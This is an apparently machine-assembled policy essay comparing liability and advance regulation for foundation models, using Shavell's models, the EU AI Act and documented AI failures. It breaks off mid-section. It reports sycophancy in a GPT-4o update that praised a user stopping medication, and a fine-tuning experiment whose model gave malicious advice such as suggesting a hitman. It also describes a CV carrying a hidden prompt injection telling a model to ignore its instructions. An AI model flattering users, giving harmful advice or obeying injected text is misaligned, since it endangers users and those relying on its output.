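# Liability after harm as a way to govern general-purpose AI when the source of failure cannot be foreseen

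## What is liability after harm, and where can a general-purpose model fail?

Liability after harm, or ex post liability, is a legal duty to pay for damage once it has happened. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a firm must follow before any harm happens, such as tests it must run or standards its data must meet. Most countries use both for cars, medicines and factories. Lawmakers now face the same choice for foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. EU law calls them general-purpose AI models, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Advance rules for these models are hard to write because a harmful output can arise from the data, the architecture, the training, later fine-tuning or the hardware, and often nobody knows which until well afterwards.

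*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. He read in a ChatGPT response that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

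Anyone writing a safety rule to prevent that answer would have needed to know in advance what might cause it. The training data may have held chemistry texts in which bromide does replace chloride, for cleaning for instance, and a data standard could have dealt with the missing context. Or the training may have favoured a quick answer over asking why the user wanted to know. The physicians could not tell, because they had no access to the man's conversation, and they wrote that they would never know for certain what he had read. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. The man's own choices also mattered, since he was running a dietary experiment on himself. A court would have to weigh those choices, but it would start from the poisoning and trace its causes. The prospect of such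 a claim leaves the developer to decide in advance which safeguards are worth paying for.

### What a claimant must prove

Claims of this sort fall mostly under tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wronged them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the advance regulation of foundation models "anemic" for now, which leaves tort law to govern them largely by default.

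Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a chapter of an open textbook, lists four elements that a claimant must establish: duty of care, breach, causation and damages. In the chapter's example, a driver who has neglected faulty brakes for years runs into an ambulance, killing the patient inside. Drivers owe a duty of care to other people on the road, driving on faulty brakes breaches it, and the death is the damage. Causation requires both that the faulty brakes actually led to the collision and that the death was a "proximate" result, meaning roughly that it is the kind of harm that makes driving on faulty brakes careless. This second requirement depends on foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have anticipated this kind of harm.

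The standard of care depends on the defendant's work. VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts* explains that someone doing a professional job must act as a reasonable professional would. For an AI developer, the natural comparison is with a reasonable developer, so the bromide patient would have to identify a precaution, perhaps a test or a warning, that such a developer would have taken and OpenAI did not.

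Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage, and that the rule covers the activity. American courts reserve it mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, and the standard example is blasting with explosives. If it applied to chatbots, the patient would have to prove that the answer caused the poisoning, but would not have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

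Product liability law requires manufacturers and sellers to pay for harm caused by defective products. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. American law distinguishes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For a design defect, many courts expect the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the claimant need not show carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

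These definitions don't refer to data, architecture or chips, which is the main attraction of liability when the source of failure is unknown. This advantage is limited, because a claimant who must prove breach or a better design has to say what the developer should have done differently. That requires examining how the system works, unless the rules of proof allow the claimant to avoid it.

### How developers build and release a foundation model

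Ramakrishnan describes a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. To train a language model, developers take a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and hide words in it. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, until it becomes good at filling the gaps. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the resulting model is versatile because predicting missing words in arbitrary sentences requires it to build an internal representation of language, which it can also use for tasks it was not trained to do.

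The developer next shapes how the model responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The developer first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves.

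No engineer writes code about bromide. They choose the text, the architecture, the reward signals and their weights, and training sets the billions of numbers that produce the answer about bromide. Engineers have to try the model to find out how it behaves. Before an update, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experts talk to the model, checks its safety and offers it to a small share of users.

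A model can change after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A developer may keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the numbers for anyone to download. Other firms, called deployers, build the model into their products and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. Wang and colleagues point out that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer may not know that this is happening or why.

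### Five sources of failure

A harmful output can come from a model's data, architecture (its mathematical structure), training, fine-tuning or hardware, which here includes the software that runs the model on its chips. The documented cases vary considerably in how much harm they did and how firmly their causes are established.

The best-traced recent example of a failure from training data is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that had appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar by April 2025. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s, in which a digitisation error had joined words from adjacent columns. The phrase later appeared in some Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. The researchers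 gave AI models snippets of the original articles to see which ones reproduced the phrase. GPT-3 consistently did, whereas the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what they knew of each model's training data, the researchers named Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages, as the most likely source.

Outsiders could identify only the most likely source of the error, because developers do not publish precise details of their training data. The harm was slight, but the case poses a problem for anyone drafting data standards. Wang and colleagues mention a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that requires disclosure of the sources or owners of datasets. A developer could have complied fully by naming Common Crawl, but that would not have helped anyone find a bad column break in a scan of a bacteriology journal. Snoswell and colleagues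 add that a simple keyword filter would also remove legitimate texts, including their own article about the error.

Of the sources of failure, architecture is the hardest to illustrate with a clear case. The closest is prompt injection, a standing weakness that David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Suppose a recruiter's software instructs a language model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may follow the hidden instruction. Conventional databases once had a similar problem, which programmers fixed by making the database treat instructions and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single stream of text and predicts what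 comes next. David C therefore doubts that the weakness will ever be fully fixed, and advises designers to limit what a model that has been manipulated this way can do.

This describes a class of attacks rather than an investigation that traced one injury to one design choice. Training also affects how easily these attacks succeed against a model. Such an investigation may be missing partly because most commercial language models share the same basic architecture, so investigators have little to compare a faulty model with. The example also complicates the assumption that regulators don't know where a failure will come from. Security specialists have had a name for prompt injection since 2022, so a regulator could know the source of this failure and still have no fix to require.

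The clearest example of a training failure in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Gerken reported for the BBC, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, that one user said ChatGPT had praised a decision to stop taking medication, and that OpenAI declined to comment on that exchange. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

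Before launch, the automated evaluations looked good and users in the small trial liked the model, but no evaluation measured flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, and the company overruled them because the other results were good. A regulator's requirement for pre-release testing would very probably not have stopped the update, since OpenAI had already done such testing.

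OpenAI has since published a more complete diagnosis of a less serious problem in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, staff found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. They found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 had already begun training. A reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't, in 76.2% of the datasets staff examined. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. No one was harmed, but OpenAI needed months to trace the habit to one reward signal even with full access to its own models and records, and an injured user would start with none of that access.

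The evidence on fine-tuning comes from an experiment rather than a released product. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were malicious, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% when the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned instead.

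In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not turn malicious, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content, and intent is difficult to write into a data standard. The effect may become predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would misbehave on afterwards.

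The boundary between training and fine-tuning is unclear. OpenAI's April update was further training of an existing model, but it is listed under training here because the developer did it as part of making its own product. A rule that treated the two stages differently would have to define a boundary that engineers do not draw consistently.

Faults in the systems that serve a model can degrade its answers while the model itself stays the same. In August 2025, users began to complain about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* later attributed the complaints to three overlapping faults of this kind. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious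 errors into code. The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip.

An inspection of the model's data, architecture and training would not have revealed the compiler fault. Claude produces text by calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking among the likeliest. Parts of that calculation ran at different numerical precision, so they could rank different words first, and the likeliest word was sometimes dropped. Engineers had patched one symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the patch, which exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the top-ranked words. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls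 limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The reported damage was poor answers and broken code.

### Why generality matters

Narrow AI systems can also fail in surprising ways, but the range of possible failures is limited. A number-plate reader can misread a plate or miss one, and someone can misuse its records. A tester can hold back photographs of plates whose characters are known, run the system on them and count the errors. According to Wang and colleagues, such testing is dependable because the task has an obvious target, the range of inputs is limited, and another tester can repeat the result. A regulator can set a limit of one misreading in a thousand without knowing how the system works.

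A foundation model has no single task to set the figure for. The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents, produce software and screen job applicants, each with its own dangers. Evaluators instead test general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues consider the link between those scores and performance in real use often tenuous. Regulators who target the model itself can rely only on features common to every use, chiefly its size and the computing power behind it. The resulting rules are, in the paper's words, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

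Wang and colleagues conclude that regulation should aim at uses and their effects instead. That is a serious alternative when the use can be recognised in advance, as with a hiring tool or a loan approval system. It would do less for the man with the sodium bromide, who asked a general chatbot about salt. Developers, like regulators, often can't recognise a use in advance. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April 2025 update that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year before and had not made a primary focus of its safety work.

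## Why can liability work when the regulator does not know the source of failure?

Developers often can't predict how people will use their models, but they know far more than any regulator about how they built them. The economic case for liability depends largely on this difference in knowledge. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made this case for accidents in general in the early 1980s.

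In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. The most relevant here is whether the public authority or the private party knows more about the risky activity. Liability works less well if the party that causes harm can't pay for it (the second factor) or is unlikely to be sued (the third). The fourth is administrative cost. Shavell concluded that existing law broadly reflects these factors, with liability controlling most ordinary accidents and regulation playing a large part where an activity endangers health or the environment.

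*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a companion paper, gives the example of someone who chops down a backyard tree that lands on the neighbour's garage. Liability suits this case because no official could know as much about the tree as its owner does, the owner can probably pay for the damage, and it will be clear who caused it. Liability works less well for exposure to a carcinogen, because lung cancer can have several causes and may appear decades later, and the claims may exceed everything the firm owns.

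Foundation models partly resemble both. A regulator trying to explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often would have started with much less information than OpenAI had. That favours liability, as with the tree. But as with the carcinogen, victims may struggle to prove what went wrong, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the developer.

### Shavell's model

Suppose a firm spends x dollars on care. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

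x + p(x)h

The best level of care is the point at which one more dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. A firm that must pay for all the harm whenever it causes an accident bears the same total as society does, spending on care plus expected harm. It therefore chooses the best level of care, and the government doesn't have to work out what that level is.

The regulator in Shavell's model knows how harm varies across firms but can't observe how much harm any particular firm would cause. It therefore sets one standard for every firm, and the best choice is the level of care that suits a firm posing the average harm. Safer firms then spend too much on care, while more dangerous firms spend too little and still comply with the law.

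Under liability, the firm in the model takes too little care whenever some victims don't sue or the harm exceeds its assets. If victims sue with probability q and the firm has assets y, it minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm and h is the size of the harm. The choice between regulation and liability thus depends on whether the regulator's ignorance does more damage than the firm's weakened incentive.

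Shavell compares liability with a uniform standard of care, using an example in which firms' accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard makes each firm spend $86.12 on care. Liability does better than that standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also when they have $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard does better when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. The point at which the standard becomes better depends on the numbers Shavell chose, but the example shows that liability can do better even when firms have a substantial chance of escaping suit and cannot always pay for all the harm they cause.

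Regulation also wins in the model if firms are similar enough, because one standard then suits nearly all of them. Differences between AI developers may therefore be a weak reason to prefer liability, since only a handful of firms train the most capable models and a regulator could study each one separately. The main difficulty is that a single foundation model can fail through any of five sources, and the regulator doesn't know which one the money should be spent on.

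Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that the model's result also holds when care has many dimensions. Here, each dimension is the developer's spending on one of the five possible sources of failure. A developer that must pay for all harm minimises its total spending plus the expected harm, so it spends on each source until another dollar there would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. A court needs to measure only the harm, whereas a regulator aiming for the same result would need to know how the probability of failure responds to spending on each source, and to find this out again after every major update.

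### An example with five sources of failure

These numbers are illustrative, since no one has measured these probabilities for a real model. Suppose a failure would cost $100m. The developer knows that fine-tuning has a 4% chance of causing it and that each of the other four sources has a 0.25% chance, for a total of 5%. A precaution costs $1m and halves the risk from one source.

The precaution for fine-tuning costs $1m and lowers the risk by two percentage points, which reduces expected harm by $2m, so a liable developer takes it. A precaution for any other source would reduce expected harm by only $125,000, so the developer takes no others. The total expected cost to society is $4m, made up of $1m for the precaution and $3m for the remaining 3% risk.

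The regulator also knows that the total risk is 5%, but believes that each source contributes 1%. Its options look like this:

| Decision | Spending on precautions | Remaining risk | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable developer fixes fine-tuning | $1m | 3% | $4m |
| Regulator mandates nothing | $0 | 5% | $5m |
| Regulator mandates data checks only | $1m | 4.875% | about $5.9m |
| Regulator mandates all five precautions | $5m | 2.5% | $7.5m |

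The regulator in this example is careful and roughly right about the overall danger. It believes each precaution would cost $1m and save $500,000, so it sensibly mandates none. Picking one source at random would cost $5.5m on average. If the regulator happened to pick fine-tuning, the cost would be $4m, the same as the developer's, so the whole advantage of liability in this example comes from what the developer knows. A developer that shared the regulator's mistaken belief would also do nothing.

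Liability's advantage also depends on the size of the harm. If a failure cost $1bn instead of $100m, even the least useful precaution would save $1.25m and cost $1m. The liable developer would buy all five precautions and the regulator would mandate all five, so it would no longer matter that the regulator doesn't know the source of failure. This is true of any harm above $800m. The regulator's ignorance is therefore the strongest argument for liability when harms are moderate and buying every precaution would be wasteful. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, which justify buying every precaution and which developers are least likely to be able to pay for.

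Incomplete enforcement can also undo this result. The fine-tuning precaution saves the developer $2m in expected damages only if the developer has to pay for all the harm it causes. If it expects to pay for less than half, the precaution saves it less than the $1m the precaution costs, so it has no financial reason to take it, and the expected cost to society returns to $5m.

### Strict liability and negligence

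The argument so far assumes strict liability. In the 2005 survey, Shavell says that negligence, like regulation, works poorly when the state has imperfect information, because both require the state to identify the right precautions. A court can't include a precaution it can't observe in the legal standard, so a developer has no legal reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. The equivalent for a developer might be how carefully its staff thought about the weights of their reward signals.

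In the five-source example, a court that believed each source carried a 1% risk would conclude that no precaution was worth its cost. It would therefore find that a developer who took no precautions had been careful. The developer would anticipate this and take none, so the outcome would be the same $5m as under the regulator.

Courts should usually be better than regulators at identifying the source of a failure, because they examine one that has already happened and can order the developer to hand over internal documents. A judge reviewing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would learn that OpenAI had overruled its expert testers, which a regulator writing rules in 2024 could not have known. Still, the dominant form of liability is negligence, which requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Holding a developer liable whatever the source of the failure is mostly a feature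 of strict liability, which courts don't yet apply to chatbots.

A stronger argument for negligence is that it costs less to administer than regulation. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2011) gives an example in which restaurants can install a $2,000 sprinkler system that cuts the long-run risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. A regulator that inspects every restaurant for sprinklers spends $500 on each. A court makes the same $500 check only after a fire. Since restaurants have already installed sprinklers to avoid liability, the expected cost per restaurant is 1% of $500, or $5. Because courts investigate so rarely, they can examine behaviour in more detail than an inspector can, which would suit a product with many possible sources of failure.

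The comparison is closer if the regulator inspects at random. With a $100,000 fine for missing sprinklers, it needs to visit only 2% of restaurants, at an expected cost of $10 per restaurant. Shavell's example assumes that a court's inquiry costs the same as an inspection. If the inquiry cost more than twice as much, random inspection would be cheaper, and a trial about the training of a language model could easily cost that much. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites several estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to administer for every dollar that victims receive. The administrative argument for liability is therefore much less secure than the argument from knowledge.

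### Criticism of the draft AI Act

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) makes a related case in examining the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The draft required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, to use data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

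Their main objection was that these criteria conflict with basic statistics. A "complete" dataset could contain one fact about everyone in a population, every fact about one person, or every fact about everyone. Only the last gives what machine learning researchers call ground truth, the correct values they use to check a dataset or a prediction. To show that a dataset has no errors, a developer needs the ground truth or at least a sample that reliably represents it. A developer that already had the full truth would have little need to train a model to predict it.

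The draft also treated all errors alike. Random lens flare in photographs makes a model less precise but doesn't bias its answers. This imprecision is serious in a self-driving car but may be tolerable in a system that only advises a person. Data collected only at certain times of day leave out everyone who was offline then, which could bias a credit score. Kretschmer and colleagues consider it crucial to avoid bias in far-reaching uses such as credit scoring, but a ban on errors doesn't direct developers' effort towards preventing it.

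Much of what affects data quality is also outside the developer's control. Publishers put articles behind paywalls, and privacy and copyright law restrict other material. Facts change, so data that was accurate during training goes out of date. Some people deliberately alter data to influence what a model produces. A developer would also have had little chance of finding the error behind "vegetative electron microscopy" in advance. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that a rule requiring perfect data could discourage firms from investing at all.

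They were equally doubtful about the draft's requirement for human oversight. An AI system can produce far more output than people can review, and checking only a sample will tend to miss rare failures. Reviewers who notice a problem may still react too slowly to prevent harm, and reviewing disturbing content can cause lasting psychological distress. Research also casts doubt on whether people can tell if an algorithm is working as intended. Experts might be able to, but they are expensive and would find the work dull.

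The sampling problem is the most persuasive of these for a general chatbot. A reviewer reading a random sample of ChatGPT's answers would almost certainly have missed the one about bromide. Reviewers' distress is a real harm of oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight fails to catch errors.

Kretschmer and colleagues would rather penalise harmful outcomes than restrict specific actions in advance, because they expect firms to find ways around advance restrictions. They argue this point but do not test it. In *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023), a shorter version for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, they compare AI to electricity, which has too many uses for lawmakers to anticipate, and contrast it with nuclear power, which they think societies are right to regulate in advance.

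The source of failure still matters under this proposal, however. Regulation would also focus on inputs, especially data, and developers could escape liability only if they had disclosed those inputs sufficiently. How developers and deployers split liability would depend on what kind of data problem caused the harm, so someone would have to establish the cause first.

This is hard to reconcile with the economic argument unless most failures begin in the data, in which case a liable firm would spend its money there anyway. The paper also counts training as an input, which would cover the reward signals behind the April 2025 update but not the compiler fault that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025. If good data records let a developer avoid liability, a developer in the five-source example might spend its $1m on those records and leave the fine-tuning problem unfixed.

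### What the final AI Act requires

EU lawmakers softened the data requirement before they passed the Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". Data must be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's intended purpose. These changes answer most of the statistical objection, although the Commission's non-binding summary of the article still describes the data simply as "free of errors". According to the Act's *Recital 67*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers wanted high-risk systems to perform safely and not become a source of unlawful discrimination. That is a reasonable ground for an advance rule, because a rejected job applicant may never learn that biased data played a part and so may never sue.

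Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but it sets no standard for data quality. A standard like Article 10's would be hard to write for a foundation model, which has no single intended purpose by which to judge whether its data are complete enough.

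The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this risk partly by its effects on health, safety and fundamental rights across the EU market. These developers must test their models, including by attacking them, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources" (activemind.legal, *Article 55*). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

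The final Act therefore requires the developer, rather than officials, to find out where a foundation model will fail. The 2023 criticism applied to a considerably more prescriptive draft, not to the law now in force for these models. Some of the underlying worry remains. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the Act still defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which assumes that someone can estimate both. Khutsishvili proposes more adaptable oversight, with categories that regulators can revise, rather than greater reliance on liability.

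### The case for advance rules

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarises the work of legal scholars who prefer advance regulation of AI to litigation. Two of them, Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, argue that advance regulation allows a collective approach to the design of AI systems, and that it can prevent harm where litigation only compensates for it. This contrast is too sharp, since liability in Shavell's model is meant to make firms prevent harm. Scherer's stronger argument is that an AI system may be difficult to control once it exists, but that doesn't make its development any harder to regulate.

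The best reply is that a regulator can write a useful rule without naming the source of failure. In the five-source example, it could order the developer to reduce the total risk from 5% to 3%. The cheapest way to comply would be to fix fine-tuning, and the total cost would be $4m, the same as under liability. The regulator would use the developer's knowledge, as liability does, but wouldn't have to wait for an accident or rely on victims to sue.

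Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers some theoretical support for rules of this kind. It models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost the travel agencies money, and the developer benefits from preventing them only through the fees it can negotiate, so it may invest too little in safety. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal safety minimum raises this investment, although a strict minimum reduces profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes that safety improves predictably with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

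A regulator can enforce a limit of 3% only if it can tell 3% from 5%, and nobody can do this reliably for a general-purpose model across all its uses. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, passed OpenAI's automated evaluations. The duty in Article 55 to look for sources of risk avoids setting a number, but the regulator must then judge whether the developer looked hard enough. A developer that expects to be held liable for failures has reason to make its assessment accurate, rather than produce the cheapest one that would satisfy the regulator.

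Regulators may also know things that developers don't. An authority that receives incident reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single firm would see. Shavell's 1983 model includes this possibility as a component of harm that only the regulator can observe. Regulation can then do better than liability if firms badly underestimate the danger, but the regulator's extra knowledge has to be substantial. In Shavell's numerical version, that knowledge concerned up to $20,000 of harm per accident, and liability alone still did better than regulation alone when firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit.

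Regulators can try to learn the sources of failure. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that even sophisticated lists of risks can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. One response Tran describes is the regulatory sandbox, where firms try out systems under supervision and regulators learn from the results. Tran also considers existing liability law poorly suited to opaque systems that several firms build together.

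Another objection is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that these errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages firms from entering a market or developing something new. It may then be worth having a regulator gather information in advance, use it to set safety standards, and reduce or remove liability for firms that comply. The regulator's standards would have to be more predictable than verdicts, but the regulator wouldn't need to know more than the developer about where a model will fail. The argument is strongest for negligence, where a court could misjudge which precautions were reasonable at each of the five possible sources of failure. Under strict liability, a court has fewer chances to make a mistake, but it still has to decide whether the model caused the harm and what damages to award.

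## What if the developer could not foresee the failure either?

The economic case for liability depends on developers knowing where their models are likely to fail, or being able to find out more cheaply than regulators can. But foundation models often surprise the people who build them. For example, OpenAI needed months to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. If developers know as little as regulators, liability loses the advantage it had in the five-source example.

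In that example, fine-tuning carried a 4% risk of a $100m failure, the other four sources carried 0.25% each, and a $1m precaution halved the risk from one source. If the developer shares the regulator's mistaken belief that each source carries a 1% risk, it buys no precautions. The expected cost is then $5m, the same as under a regulator that mandates nothing.

### Why liability still rewards investigation

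A liable developer still has a reason to look for the weak source. Suppose it suspects that one source carries a 4% risk and the others 0.25% each, but does not know which is which. Its estimate for each source is still 1%, so it buys no precautions. If it could identify the weak source, it would buy the right precaution and bring the total expected cost down to $4m. Finding the weak source is therefore worth up to $1m to a developer that will bear the loss, and an investigation with a 50% chance of success would be worth up to $500,000.

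The reward for investigating peaks at $3m, when a failure would cost $200m. Above that level, even a developer that can't tell the sources apart will buy all five precautions, so investigating only saves it from buying unnecessary ones. At $800m the reward disappears, because every precaution is then worth its price. A developer facing a larger harm would still gain from inventing a better precaution.

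The incentive also depends on whether the developer suspects that something is wrong. A developer that is certain each source carries exactly 1% would see no point in investigating. In *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the economic literature, Ben-Shahar (1997) explains that firms respond to their own estimate of an accident's probability, whatever the true probability is. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi pointed out in 1975 that liability can't deter someone who puts that probability at zero. Shavell extended the point in 1980 to accidents whose probability people seriously underestimate. Lawsuits over such accidents cost money and do little to prevent the next one, which is an economic reason to excuse unforeseeable harm.

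There are also economic reasons not to excuse the developer. People who cannot foresee a particular accident may still know that an activity tends to produce surprises. In Ben-Shahar's example, handing a loaded gun to a child creates many risks that nobody could list in advance, but liability can still discourage people from doing it. A firm that must pay for improbable harms also has more reason to study them. Ben-Shahar therefore suggests a doctrine of "expensive foreseeability", which would excuse only those harms that would have cost too much to anticipate.

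Developers of foundation models know that their models can fail in ways nobody predicted, and they run evaluations partly for that reason. They are therefore much closer to the adult with the gun than to someone who sees no risk. How much they foresee also depends on how hard they try. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts have not thought of many of the risks of the most capable models, partly because people infer future dangers from past experience. They propose systematically generating catastrophe scenarios, then estimating how likely and how damaging each would be. Under Ben-Shahar's doctrine, a court could ask what such an exercise would have cost the developer and whether it would probably have revealed the danger.

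### How foreseeability limits negligence

American courts consider foreseeability at up to three points in a negligence case, as Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). A judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. A surprising failure could defeat the claim at any of these points.

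Much depends on how specifically the court describes the harm that the developer should have foreseen. The bromide patient could argue that OpenAI should have expected some people to follow a chatbot's dietary advice and poison themselves. OpenAI could reply that nobody would have predicted a man replacing his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Both descriptions are accurate, but the harm looks foreseeable only under the broader one.

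When deciding breach, most state courts use the broader kind of description. They ask what dangers the defendant's conduct created and don't require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

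Proximate cause is less predictable. Courts ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", but they also consider what happened to the particular victim. Abungu warns that a claim may fail if the harm came through an unexpected chain of events, or if the victim was outside the area of foreseeable danger. However, in two of the cases that Abungu cites here, the courts treated the injuries as foreseeable, although the sequences were at least as strange as the one that led to the bromide poisoning. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed.

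Abungu is most concerned about the duty of care. Courts in a few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, and leave it to the jury at later stages. Most states still consider it, and their judges typically examine the particular injury or risk. A judge who finds an AI system's behaviour too unusual to foresee could therefore end the case before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes that judges instead reason in categories, accepting that autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight) may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The details of the case would matter only for breach and proximate cause.

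Abungu argues that unpredictability should not excuse developers from liability, because they choose to accept it in exchange for performance. They could use simple decision trees or systems of written rules, which people can follow step by step, but they prefer complex neural networks because these are more accurate.

This argument is less convincing for foundation models than for narrow systems, because nobody knows how to build anything like ChatGPT out of decision trees. The developer had to choose between an opaque model and no model of this kind. It could still decide whether to release the model, when, and to whom. Two American law professors, Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, disagree about how well negligence law can deal with the release decision.

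### The dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan

Their dispute concerns a model that everyone knows might do something dangerous, although nobody knows how to prevent it. The victim may find it harder to name something a careful developer would have done differently than to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

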